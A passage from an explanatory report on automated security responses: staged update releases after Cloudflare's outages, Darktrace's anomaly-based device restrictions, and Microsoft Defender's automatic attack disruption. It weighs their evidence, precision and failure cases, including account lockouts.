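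Cloudflare promised similar changes after the November outage but had not finished them when the December one occurred. Its plan for preventing further outages, *Code Orange* (2025), set a target of the end of March 2026, and the company announced later that spring that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone now releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare also gave more staff emergency access to its tools, because its security controls had kept engineers from the systems they needed during both outages.

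Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change in the same repair program. The failure was in a new automated process for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses, which engineers were introducing because they considered the manual process dangerous.

### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

Vendors put security software in the kernel because from there it can observe everything, including each program that starts and each file a program writes, and can block an action before it takes effect. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike wrote that Windows needed considerable work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

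Microsoft has since built an alternative, the Windows endpoint security platform, which it gave to a group of security companies for private testing in 2025. Windows handles the sensitive work in the kernel and notifies the security product of relevant events. The product runs as an ordinary program, applies its detection rules and can request that Windows block an action. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running. The first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and the system that manages other internal resources. It also includes a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

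Microsoft's *What's next* announced the platform's general availability on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Security products may still run in the kernel, however. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports a schedule covering eight vendors, including Bitdefender and Sophos, and notes that others need not abandon their drivers immediately. It adds that a security program outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. The platform would not have saved McAfee's customers, because a security product can still send Windows a request to block the wrong file.

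### What slower updates cost

Testing an update delays its protection for most machines. Cloudflare made this argument in its account of the November outage, where it called frequent and rapid distribution of the bot file critical because attackers change tactics quickly. The concern is valid, since a new definition that arrived an hour after Slammer appeared would have been useless.

The trade-off resembles the action threshold for a single alarm. Let q be the probability that an update disables machines, H the cost of each disabled machine, a the probability that a machine suffers an attack during the delay that the update would have stopped, and D the damage from that attack. If the early group is small and reliably reveals the fault, waiting is worthwhile when:

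q × H > a × D

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one update in 10,000 disables machines and each machine costs $500 to repair. Waiting then saves about five cents per machine per update. If an attack does $20,000 of damage, as for the office laptop, waiting an hour costs more than it saves only if more than one machine in 400,000 would suffer that attack during the hour. A fast worm would easily exceed this rate. The threat addressed by Channel File 291 almost certainly fell below it, since the file's purpose was to collect information about possible new attack techniques. The formula also understates the savings from waiting, because repairing millions of machines at once costs more per machine than repairing a few at a time.

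Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion a month after the November outage, writing that near-instant changes across its whole network are useful but "rarely necessary". Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

Vendors can release updates gradually and still release them often. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that during 2026 Microsoft began delivering updates to Defender's endpoint detection software separately from the monthly Windows updates, so that improvements arrive sooner. An update released in stages over an hour still arrives weeks earlier than one held until the end of the month. For the rare worm that spreads too fast even for staged release, a vendor needs a faster route and a person who decides that the emergency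 justifies using it. Cloudflare's engineers used such a route in December 2025 for a less urgent task, turning off a test tool.

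## Restricting devices that depart from their learned behavior

Signatures describe attacks that someone has already studied, and fixed rules block only what the people who wrote them anticipated. In March 2017, one company's firewall was supposed to block Remote Desktop connections to computers outside its network. These connections let one computer control another. The firewall rule identified them by their usual port number, so it missed a machine that used port 30005. That machine stayed connected to an outside server for more than ten minutes and downloaded nearly four megabytes. According to Darktrace's *Every rule has an exception*, the connections stood out because no other machine on the network had been seen contacting that server.

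Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that learns how each device normally behaves and can restrict a device that departs from this pattern. The company has sold the restricting component as Antigena, then RESPOND, and now Autonomous Response. This approach needs no signature, but a departure from normal behavior shows only that something is new, whereas a match with a good signature is evidence of a particular attack.

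### From a connection to a restriction

Darktrace typically works from a copy of internal network traffic, which a switch can supply, according to Cyberseer's *Darktrace FAQs*. According to Darktrace's *Machine Learning* (2016), a device's profile includes which servers it uses, how much data it moves, when it is active, which login credentials it uses and which domain names it looks up. The software also groups devices that behave alike, so it can judge an accountant's laptop partly by what other accountants' laptops do.

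It then compares new activity with the profile and combines many weak signs into one estimate of how likely the device is to be compromised. Suppose attackers control one laptop in 10,000, and the laptop from the first example contacts unfamiliar machines, which is 20 times as likely on a compromised laptop as on a healthy one. It also sends an unusual amount of data (10 times as likely) and does so at two in the morning, an unusual hour (5 times as likely). Multiplying these invented figures gives 1,000, which raises the odds of compromise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:10, a probability of about 9%.

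The true probability would be much lower if one harmless cause, such as the inventory tool, often produced all three oddities together. The figures of 20, 10 and 5 are also hard to know, because observing a healthy network shows how rare each oddity is on healthy machines but not how common it is on compromised ones. A learned score is therefore better for ranking devices by suspicion than for estimating the probability that the action threshold requires.

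The response depends on more than a score. In Darktrace, a "model" is a named set of conditions that can have an action attached. For example, a model might require a download from a rare address followed by a new outgoing connection. The conditions work much like a written rule, except that the learned profile determines what counts as rare or new on the network.

### What the software can do to a device

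Darktrace lists actions ranging from blocking one kind of connection to cutting a device off. The company calls a device's normal behavior its "pattern of life".

| Action | What it blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Block matching connections | One kind of connection, such as outgoing file transfers to port 21 | Everything else |
| Enforce the group's pattern of life | Anything unusual for both the device and similar devices | What the device or its peers normally do |
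| Enforce the device's pattern of life | Anything unusual for this device | Its own usual connections |
| Block all outgoing traffic | Every connection the device tries to start | Possibly connections that others start |
| Quarantine | All traffic to and from the device | Only work that needs no network |

Quarantine here means cutting a device off from the network, not isolating a file as antivirus software does. Blocks and pattern-of-life restrictions last for a set time, according to Darktrace's *Antigena Endpoint*.

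Darktrace (2018) gives a hypothetical example of how the restrictions tighten. Malware on a device contacts its controller in Portugal, and the software blocks that one connection. When the malware tries other routes, the software limits the device first to the usual connections of its group, and then to its own usual connections. Meanwhile, the user can still open the usual applications and shared files.

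Enforcing a pattern of life amounts to writing a list of permitted connections automatically. To write the list by hand, an administrator would have to know every server that each laptop uses. But an intruder can still use any connection on the list. For example, if a laptop normally saves files to the accounts department's shared drive, ransomware on the laptop may be able to encrypt that drive.

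Customers can also use the software to enforce company policy, for example by blocking Google Drive or the Tor anonymity network. This use falls outside automated response as defined here because it doesn't require an attack, but it interrupts the same people through the same mechanism.

### Resets and firewalls

Darktrace works from a copy of the traffic, so it cannot drop packets itself. It can instead interrupt a connection by sending forged resets, a method called session sniping that Scarfone and Mell described as out of use. Session sniping was too slow to stop worms, but ransomware may need minutes to encrypt a shared drive, so a reset that arrives after the first few files are encrypted can still protect the rest.

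Vectra's *TCP reset does not stop modern attacks* lists the method's weaknesses. A forged reset must carry a sequence number close to the one the receiver expects, and on a fast connection that number changes rapidly. Some routers discard packets with forged senders. An attacker who controls both ends of a connection can configure them to ignore resets, and any attacker can open a new connection or use UDP, which has no resets. These objections apply mostly to an intruder's link with an outside server. A company's own file server will normally accept a valid reset, so the method should work better against ransomware spreading inside the network. Vectra also describes serious outages that resets caused, but it is a competitor and doesn't name the customers.

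A firewall is more reliable because it sits in the traffic's path. Darktrace can use Cisco firewalls to block connections, including UDP ones. But a firewall blocks only traffic that passes through it, and two laptops in the same office can often communicate without going through one. Darktrace can also use another vendor's endpoint agent to isolate a machine.

### Confirmation mode and active mode

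In human confirmation mode, an analyst must approve each action, which takes one tap in a phone app. In active mode, the software acts at once. Customers can choose a mode for the whole organization or for particular devices and groups, and can limit automatic action to certain hours, devices or events. A hospital could require approval for its servers at all times, and for office laptops only during the day, when analysts are at work.

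Darktrace says many customers start in confirmation mode and switch to fully autonomous operation "within weeks". *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022) describes one such start. Nichols was a security analyst at the motoring organization, which had nobody ready to respond to an attack at three in the morning. The software took about two weeks to learn the network. It never quarantined a device, and his team found its proposed actions "extremely accurate" and minimally disruptive.

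A period in confirmation mode, like the simulation mode of an intrusion prevention system, lets analysts estimate precision on their own network if they count the proposed actions they would have rejected. Nichols's article on Darktrace's blog gives no such count.

In confirmation mode, an AI assistant, rather than a person, may sometimes confirm a restriction. In November 2026, Darktrace released a connection that lets customers' AI assistants query its products and list active and pending restrictions. For a product that monitors generative AI use, an assistant can also confirm or extend a restriction. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions and offers a read-only connection.

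### A ransomware attack stopped after four files

Darktrace's *How ransomware unfolds with and without Autonomous Response* describes an attack on a customer that used active mode. A device began making unusual file-sharing connections and looking up the names behind various IP addresses, as intruders do to map a network. It opened hundreds of files on shared drives that it had not used before, then started to encrypt them.

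One second after detecting the ransomware, the software blocked the device's anomalous connections for five minutes. By then the ransomware had encrypted four files. The software then quarantined the device for 24 hours, which kept it from reaching the server or any other machine.

The first step, a five-minute block, was a narrow response. On its own, it might only have delayed the encryption unless someone had intervened in time or the software had renewed the block. The quarantine that followed was much broader, but the evidence was also much stronger by then. If the device had been running a legitimate encryption tool, its user could have lost a day's work before the quarantine expired.

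The same document describes an attack on a Canadian defense contractor that had switched on active mode for only a few devices. The attack encrypted unprotected devices but not those few. This comes closest to a controlled comparison in Darktrace's accounts, but the company doesn't say how many devices there were or how the contractor chose them.

### XorDDoS and the approval that came too late

XorDDoS is malware that recruits Linux machines into denial-of-service attacks. Darktrace (2022) reports how it infected a device belonging to a customer whose software was in confirmation mode. The device came online on 10 August and accepted remote logins from the internet. Over the next five days, outsiders tried and failed thousands of times to log in. Around midnight on 15 August, an outside connection logged in successfully, lasted about an hour and a half, and uploaded 3.3 megabytes.

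| Local time, 15 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:07 | The device downloads a ZIP file from a server in Iraq |
| 06:36 | The software proposes blocking all outgoing connections for an hour |
| 06:59 | The device downloads two programs disguised as text files, probably XorDDoS |
| 07:01 | It begins trying to reach the malware's controllers |
| 08:54 | The customer's staff quarantine it by hand |

An analyst had 23 minutes to approve the block before the malware arrived, but probably nobody was at work. The damage was limited because the customer's firewall seems to have stopped the malware from reaching its controllers.

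Active mode would probably have stopped the 06:59 download, but Darktrace's conclusion that it would have prevented the attack entirely is doubtful. The proposed block covered only outgoing connections, while the intruder had used an incoming login and might have uploaded the malware the same way. The block would also have expired at 07:36, more than an hour before staff responded, unless later alarms had led the software to renew it.

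The evidence for the block was weaker than the outcome suggests. The server in Iraq was a mirror site, which holds copies of software for anyone to download, and Darktrace found no outside information linking the site or the ZIP file to an attack. The detection relied on the download being unusual. But the device was five days old, and engineers setting up a new server often download software from places it has never contacted. The same block could easily have interrupted their work.

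The software had also raised an alarm about incoming remote logins on 12 August, more than two days before the break-in. If someone had blocked access to that service from the internet at that point, the attackers could not have used it to get in.

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a slower failure in confirmation mode. The software proposed blocking one address and port, then all outgoing traffic from the infected device, and eventually full quarantine. Nobody approved any of these actions, and the ransomware encrypted files from 40 devices. The attack lasted five days, so an analyst who checked the proposals once a day could have stopped it, and active mode would have made up for a lack of attention rather than slow human reactions.

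Darktrace chooses which cases to publish, and in all of these the suspicion proved correct. They are good evidence that the software can detect some real attacks early and, where it was active, interrupt them. They provide almost no evidence of its precision, which requires a count of every restriction, including those on people doing their jobs. A product with a precision of 2% would still stop 20 real attacks in every 1,000 restrictions, enough to supply a company blog with successful cases. Reports of what active mode would have done are weaker evidence, because nobody observed how the attacker would have responded.

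### Why unusual behavior is a poor guide to attacks

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out the main case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They noted that researchers published many papers on it, but few organizations used it on working networks. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the problems where machine learning had succeeded.

Machine learning is good at recognizing things similar to the examples it was trained on. A program trained on many examples of spam and ordinary email can sort a new message into one group or the other. An anomaly detector has only examples of normal traffic, so it has to treat anything unlike them as suspect. This would work if the examples covered all normal behavior, but people on real networks keep doing legitimate things they have never done before.

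Suppose a company has 5,000 devices, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of doing something legitimate but entirely new. Even a detector that measures novelty perfectly will raise an average of five false alarms a day. Better statistics cannot remove these alarms, because the behavior is new. Sommer and Paxson call the distance between "unusual" and "malicious" a semantic gap. Closing it requires knowledge that is not in the traffic, such as whether the company has just hired a contractor or changed its backup provider.

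Sommer and Paxson also compared the consequences of errors. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but in intrusion detection a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can compromise a whole organization. Network traffic also varies so much over short periods that it is hard to define what is normal, and researchers lacked realistic public data on which to test their detectors. Sommer and Paxson still saw uses for machine learning. They advised researchers to aim at a specific kind of attack, and thought the methods better suited to finding variations of known attacks than entirely new ones.

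### Whether a mild restriction makes errors cheap

Darktrace replies that the response need only "interrupt the unusual". If each of the five false alarms leads to a five-minute block on unfamiliar connections, most of the people affected may not notice, whereas 24-hour quarantines would cut five people a day off from the network. The milder action has a lower action threshold, so vaguer evidence can justify it.

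This answers part of the objection well. Sommer and Paxson were writing about systems that raise alarms for people, and a short restriction can contain an attack before anyone has worked out what the alarm means. But analysts still have to spend time working that out before the restriction expires. If they don't, the software must either let a possible attack resume or extend the restriction, which would then no longer be a minor disruption.

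Blocking only unusual activity can also interrupt important work. An engineer restoring servers after a failure may connect to many machines she rarely uses, at an odd hour, and move a lot of data. Enforcing her laptop's pattern of life would stop the repair, even though her email would still work. Mistakes can also affect many devices at once. When a company moves everyone to a new video-calling service, thousands of devices start contacting the same unfamiliar servers on the same morning, and comparing a device with its peer group doesn't help until enough of the group has switched.

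In a January 2025 post, Darktrace acknowledged that critics often say anomaly detection produces many false positives. It responded by pointing to a second program, Cyber AI Analyst, which investigates alarms automatically and passes on the ones that matter. This can save analysts a lot of work, but it protects users from a wrong block only if the investigation finishes before the response begins, which is difficult when the response takes one second.

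### Independent tests

The clearest outside count of Darktrace's false alarms comes from an old test, Tolly's *Evaluating the Evolution of Network Traffic Analysis* (2019), which compared Darktrace with a product from a rival, Awake Security. Awake paid for the test and supplied the attack scenarios. The testers ran five scripted attacks on the live network of a technology company that already used Darktrace.

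Darktrace recognized two of the five attacks. It raised 60 alerts about the test machines, of which Tolly judged four accurate, or just under 7%. The report's summary gives 13.5%, which doesn't match its count. The other 56 alerts concerned Dropbox, which the testers' scripts for ordinary office work used but the attacks did not. Two of the four accurate alerts came from a model that treats any domain name ending in .ru as suspicious, so those two came more from a fixed rule than from learned behavior. Awake's product recognized all five attacks, and one of its 20 alerts was irrelevant.

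The choice of attacks favored Awake. Both products also learned from traffic that already included some malicious activity, which is realistic but handicaps a product that treats whatever it has learned as normal. Tolly counted alerts rather than responses, and Darktrace might never have restricted a device for using Dropbox. The 7% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often active mode interrupts legitimate work.

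Other outside evaluations have focused on detecting attacks. A US center that works with the military's Cyber Command tested Darktrace's government product against five exploits over two months, according to Cambridge Network's *Independent technical evaluation technology advancement center finds Darktrace Federal cyber*. SE Labs' *Breach Response Detection Test* (2021) ran full attack chains against a VMware network product. BTW Media's *Darktrace is only as strong as the anomaly decision* concludes that public evidence supports the claim that analysts' workload fell at some customers, but doesn't prove that false positives are low everywhere.

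No known independent test of Darktrace's false positives is more recent than Tolly's, and no known independent study has measured drift, the loss of accuracy as a network changes and the learned profile goes out of date. Darktrace's software keeps revising its profiles, which should reduce drift, but the right speed is hard to choose. If a profile takes a month to accept a new backup server, the software may interrupt backups for a month. If it takes two days, an intruder's small nightly transfers to the same outside server could become part of the laptop's pattern of life by the end of the week.

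## Cutting off devices and accounts on combined evidence

Darktrace monitors a laptop mainly through its network traffic, which seldom shows that the owner has just opened a fraudulent email or that someone abroad has signed in to her account. Microsoft sells security software for computers, accounts, email and cloud services, so it can compare events across all of them. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender products, uses this combined evidence to cut off devices and accounts before an analyst has reviewed it.

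The feature covers human-directed ransomware attacks and email fraud in which a criminal takes over a mailbox and persuades the owner's colleague or customer to send money. Partyka (2024), in *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption*, cites about 21,000 complaints to the FBI about such fraud in 2022, compared with 2,300 about ransomware. A sensor on the company network may record almost nothing of the fraud, because the criminal signs in to a cloud mailbox from outside that network.

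### From scattered signals to a restriction

According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident, then identifies which assets the attacker controls, and then restricts them.

Suppose an accountant receives an email with a link to a fake sign-in page. Ten minutes later, someone signs in to her account from a country she has never worked in and creates a mailbox rule that hides messages from the bank. The account then starts opening folders on several file servers. Each event could be innocent, since people click on links, travel and tidy their mailboxes, but a single harmless cause is unlikely to explain all four. An inventory tool might explain the file server activity, but not the foreign sign-in or the mailbox rule. Signals from separate services can therefore be much stronger evidence than several oddities in one device's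 traffic, which often have the same cause.

The second stage matters because an incident usually involves more assets than the attacker controls. In this example, the criminal has the accountant's password but not her laptop, so disconnecting the laptop would stop her work without stopping the fraud. Sometimes the right account is hard to find. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (DorFenigshtein, 2025) describes a malicious program that runs as a Windows service, under the operating system's own account. The alarm doesn't include a user, so Defender looks up who created the service.

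Microsoft's researchers and models determine what counts as sufficient evidence, and customers don't write the rules. The company says its methods include graph models (which represent links between accounts and devices), decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Microsoft describes an early case of email fraud in which Defender disabled the compromised account in the middle of the exchange, and nobody acted on the criminal's wire transfer instructions.

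A later case from Microsoft gives exact times for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Between 08:30 and 09:22 one morning, a QNET user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to contact the attacker's server. At 09:23:20, two detection engines raised alarms. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alarms and choose a response, 14 to start it and 12 to finish, cutting the computer off from the network at 09:25:28. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity.

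The 128 seconds are counted from the alarm, which came after the user had opened the file and the attacker's second program had started. The evidence was also less varied than in the accountant's case. Both engines analyzed the same activity on the same computer, so a harmless script that triggered one could well have triggered the other, although Microsoft calls them independent.

### Where each action takes effect

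Defender has five main restrictions, which differ most in what enforces them.

| Action | What enforces it | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Endpoint agents on other computers | Traffic between those computers and the suspect device | Machines without an agent, and the internet |
| Contain IP address | Endpoint agents on other computers | Traffic with the address of a device that Defender doesn't manage | The same |
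| Contain user | Endpoint agents on the computers the account tries to use | Sign-ins, access to files and remote commands | Cloud services, and machines without an agent |
| Disable user | The service that holds the account | New sign-ins that depend on that service | Possibly sessions that are already open |
| Isolate device | The endpoint agent on the suspect device | Nearly all of its traffic | Other devices and accounts that the attacker controls |

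Containing a device works even if the device has no security software, because other protected computers nearby block it. In the original version, which analysts started by hand, those computers also recognized the device if it changed its address, and blocked the new address instead of the old one, according to My TechDecisions. But trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) points out that containment does nothing useful for a laptop in a coffee shop, where no other protected computers are nearby and the attacker's connection runs straight to the internet. Isolation stops that connection if the laptop has a working agent.

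Containing a user and disabling a user protect against different attackers. Microsoft disables an account through the organization's domain controllers (the servers that check sign-ins on a Windows network), through Entra ID, its cloud service for accounts, or through both if the two share the account. Disabling the accountant's account would keep the criminal from signing in to her mailbox again, but containing it would not, because containment restricts the account only on computers with the agent.

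However, an intruder who has taken over a domain controller can enable the account again. Microsoft therefore sends the containment order to every protected computer, and each one refuses the account even if the domain controller has enabled it. The agent on each computer can reject sign-ins, block access to shared files, restrict the remote commands that intruders use to move between machines, and end sessions that are already open. These restrictions apply even to a domain administrator's account, which normally has access to everything.

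An organization can also re-enable a disabled account by accident. Microsoft warns customers that scripts meant to keep every current employee's account working could let the attacker back in during the attack.

### Two attacks on a protected network

Microsoft describes an attack on an industrial engineering company that began on a Sunday evening in June 2023, by a group that used the Akira ransomware. The intruders worked mostly from machines without Defender's agent, but they also reached several servers that had it, which set off alarms. Defender contained the account they were using. About half an hour into the attack, the intruders tried to use that account to encrypt the company's computers over the network, but the protected computers blocked the attempt. They tried again later that day with other accounts, which Defender also contained.

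The second case began at a medical research laboratory at about four on a Friday morning in August 2023. Intruders used a machine without the agent to reset the password of an old administrator account, scanned the network and connected to a database server that had the agent. Defender contained the account, and the other protected computers stopped accepting its file-sharing connections.

Containment gave the laboratory's analysts time, which was probably what they needed most at four in the morning, but the intruders were still on the network. The analysts then had to end the intruders' sessions on two servers and disable the administrator account in Active Directory. Microsoft wrote in its announcement of the feature that the analysts "didn't even have to lift a finger", but its own researchers, in a longer account, call this work critical to getting the intruders out.

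Both networks had machines without the agent, which the intruders could keep using and Defender could not save from encryption. DorFenigshtein describes the same pattern at a large company that used security software from several vendors. The domain controllers with Defender survived the attack, and those with a competitor's product did not. The comparison is useful, but Microsoft picked the case and doesn't say how many servers were in each group.

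### How the feature has grown

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch, with contain device and disable user |
| October 2023 | Contain user, in preview and on by default |
| By 2024 | Actions in SAP, business software that many companies use for orders and payments |
| April 2025 | Contain IP address, and partial blocks for critical servers |
| May 2026 | Isolate device, in preview |
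| By mid-2026 | Actions on Okta and Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, in preview |
| November 2026 | Disabling of compromised GitHub accounts |

The launch date comes from Microsoft. The website trackr.live lists the two original actions but dates the launch to October 2023, apparently a mix-up with the addition of the "contain user" action. Okta manages sign-ins for other companies, AWS is Amazon's cloud platform, and GitHub hosts programmers' code. The Okta and AWS actions require Microsoft Sentinel, which collects security records from other vendors' systems.

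For its first year or so, the feature mostly cut off a company's own computers and Windows accounts. It can now also lock a person out of services that Microsoft doesn't run, and since November 2025 it has restricted some assets that the attacker has not yet reached. The list of actions is still fixed, and most of them are modest on their own. But disabling an account that gives access to a company's mail, cloud servers and code interrupts far more work than blocking its connections to one file server.

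### Time limits, partial blocks and exclusions

Isolation is the most disruptive action Defender can take on a single computer, so Microsoft has limited it. It applies only to workstations with the agent. An isolated computer stays connected to Defender so that analysts can still investigate it, and customers can exempt chosen programs or destinations. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, isolation ends automatically after a defined period, or earlier if an analyst releases the computer.

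Releasing a computer from isolation can still go wrong. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that a release takes effect only when the agent next contacts Microsoft. If all of a computer's traffic goes through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office), isolation cuts the VPN, and the agent may be unable to reach Microsoft until the user disconnects the VPN. Isolation can also start late. If a laptop is switched off when Defender orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live, so the owner might lose her connection on Wednesday because of something that happened on Monday.

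Microsoft warns analysts that releasing a device too early could let the attacker resume the attack. A timer can release a device too early if nobody has investigated before it expires.

Cutting off a domain controller, or a server that looks up names or assigns addresses on the network, would stop people throughout the company from signing in. According to *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), Defender blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using on such a server and leaves its essential functions running, instead of cutting the server off. The same reasoning made a partial block attractive for the hospital server, where the milder action had a far lower threshold.

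But the hospital server is neither a workstation nor a domain controller. The rule that limits isolation to workstations does not exempt it from containment, because the contain device action still applies to servers, according to trackr.live. If every ward computer blocks communication with the server, the effect is the same as isolating it. The hospital would have to make sure that Defender classifies the server as critical, or exclude it.

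Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* tells administrators how to exempt particular accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices, and advises against doing so. Each group of devices has an automation level, and three of the levels are labeled "Semi". According to Microsoft, the Semi level allows attack disruption to act without manual approval, which includes cutting off a computer. An administrator could reasonably conclude otherwise, because the description of the strictest Semi level, "Semi - require approval for all folders", says that all remediation actions require approval. Those approvals apply to the repair of individual files.

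To exclude a group from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off Defender's automatic investigations for that group. To turn disruption off for the whole organization, the customer must open a support case. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, a post on Microsoft's forum, mtcsb (2024) asked for a way to run one of the products in detect-only mode, having found only a list for exempting users one at a time. Opting out through a support case comes close to what mtcsb wanted, because the customer still receives the alarms. But this is awkward for an organization that only wants to watch the feature for a month before trusting it, as simulation mode allows with an intrusion prevention system.

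An analyst can undo any of the actions, but first has to know that Defender took them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports an incident from spring 2025 that the security student Marcio Enriquez describes in a research paper. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize Defender was responsible, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an intruder moving through the network and called in the security leadership.

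Defender had correctly detected the password theft, and the confusion afterward caused the harm. Microsoft has since made Defender's actions easier to follow. According to its change list, a searchable table of disruption events entered preview in July 2025, and a view of the restrictions still in force followed in April 2026.

### What a precision of 99% means

Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of "99% or higher" for containment actions, based on production data. Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of its detectors. If each detection leads to one action, 10,000 actions could include up to 100 wrong ones.

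Microsoft reported in *defender news* in November 2026 that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. If that figure counts only correct detections and precision is exactly 99%, Defender would also make nearly 700 wrong detections a month. The true number may be much lower, since Microsoft claims precision of at least 99%. One wrong detection may also restrict several devices and accounts at once.

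A 99% probability is more than enough to justify most actions. By the formula for the action threshold, acting at that probability is worthwhile unless a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. The threshold was just under 1% for the office laptop and 25% for the hospital server. The more important problem is that the 99% is an average and may not apply to the particular server, account or company the analyst is examining.

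A 99% average can include a detector that is much less accurate. One detector might account for 9,500 of those 10,000 actions, with 20 mistakes, and another for the other 500, with 80 mistakes. The second detector would be wrong about one time in six. Microsoft tries to prevent this by first running each new detector in audit mode, without acting on its detections, and releasing only those that meet its quality requirements. This is sensible but hard to do well when attacks are rare. A detector that has been right 20 times out of 20 could easily have a true error rate of 10%. It takes about 300 detections without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

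Precision varies even more between companies, because it depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose the same detectors wrongly cut off one device or account a year at each of two companies. One company is under constant attack, and Defender correctly stops 99 attacks there each year, for a precision of 99%. The other is attacked once every two years, so even if Defender stops every attack, two thirds of its actions there are mistakes, although the software is no worse. Companies under heavy attack account for most of the actions, so they dominate Microsoft's average. A company with unusual administrative tools might see even lower precision if the tools look like an intruder's and set off the same detector every week.

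Precision also counts all mistakes equally. A wrongly contained laptop and a wrongly disabled administrator each count as one, however many people they affect.

Another difficulty is how Microsoft decides which detections were right. It combines the output of machine-learning models, correlation across its products and expert judgment. The first two are much like the methods that produced the detections. If a legitimate backup program looks like ransomware to both the detector and the model that checks it, the mistake may be counted as a success. Expert review and customer complaints should catch some of these cases, but Microsoft can learn little when a customer releases a device without comment.

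No known independent study has tested the 99% figure. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has not published a false-positive rate for the broader deployment, and its case studies are anecdotes. A good check would be to take a random sample of actions from many customers and ask each customer's analysts what had really happened. A single organization can do this with its table of disruption events, but would usually have too few events to learn much. Five correct actions and no mistakes would be consistent with 99% precision, but a system with 80% precision would produce the same record about a third of the time.

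### The attacks below the bar

Requiring near certainty reduces false positives but leaves some real attacks without an automatic response. The accountant's foreign sign-in might indicate a 30% chance of an attack, which would be ample reason to end her session and ask her to sign in again but is far below 99%. Analysts have to handle such alarms as usual.

DorFenigshtein gives some idea of what the bar excluded. In 2025 Microsoft began to treat alarms on domain controllers and similar servers differently, reasoning that these have less routine activity than ordinary computers, so an alarm there is more likely to be real. In 40% of the incidents that triggered the new method, Defender stopped the attack several days earlier than it otherwise would have. Another 40% were attacks that it had previously missed. These figures show that a system with high precision can still miss many attacks,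 but they don't measure what share of all attacks still gets past, because they cover only incidents in which the new method fired.

Microsoft reported in October 2023 that disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption, which implies that attackers still encrypted about one in eleven. The figure comes from Microsoft's internal data, and it isn't clear whether it includes attacks that Defender never recognized.

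### When every action is correct and the network still goes down

Enriquez (2026) proposes the term "autonomous defense induced disruption", also the paper's title, for attacks that make security software shut out the organization it protects. To test such an attack, he built a small network with 18 users and simulated an intruder's activity across many of their accounts. CSO Online reports that Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

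These actions could all count as correct by Microsoft's measure, because the accounts were behaving as an intruder's would. The failure was that the eighteenth restriction was imposed without regard to the previous seventeen. Losing one compromised account is a small interruption for a company of 18, but nobody inside can reverse the restrictions once the last administrator is disabled. Enriquez calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges and for system-wide limits.

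The shutdown may have been the lesser harm, because an attacker who can act through many accounts has already done serious damage and might otherwise have used them to encrypt everything. The test laboratory also had only 18 users, far fewer than most of Microsoft's customers have, and one result there doesn't show how often this would work elsewhere. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and exclude particular assets where necessary.

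Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, which published the paper, told CSO Online that attackers could use an unconfigured system to lock administrators out and so delay the response to the real attack. Excluding one closely monitored emergency administrator account from the automated response would let administrators regain access. Like any exemption, it would also help intruders, so the organization would have to guard the account's password unusually well.

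### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On a Saturday morning in April 2025, administrators in many organizations found that Microsoft had blocked some of their users. The blocks came from Entra ID, not from attack disruption. Entra ID's risk-detection service, Entra ID Protection, raises an alarm when it detects signs that someone has stolen a user's credentials. Customers can set a policy that refuses sign-ins from high-risk accounts.

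Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one such case, in which the article's writer could not sign in to Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Entra listed the reason as leaked credentials. The audit log showed that at 05:01 UTC a component called MACE Credential Revocation had changed a date on the account, which invalidated the user's existing refresh tokens. A refresh token lets an app stay signed in without asking for the password again. Microsoft had installed the component in the organization's system at 05:00:42, at most about a minute earlier.

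The timing pointed to a new feature called MACE (Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange), which distributes warnings about leaked credentials. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reports that many administrators thought MACE was producing false positives. Some of the affected accounts had passwords that were not used anywhere else. One administrator with about half a dozen blocked users found no suspicious sign-ins or other alarms, only a risk level that had jumped from zero to high.

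According to Microsoft, it discovered a day earlier, on Friday, 18 April, that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, when they should have held only information about the tokens. Anyone who could read those logs might have used a token to get into an account, so Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it inadvertently generated alarms that the users' credentials might have leaked. It had no indication that anyone had misused the tokens.

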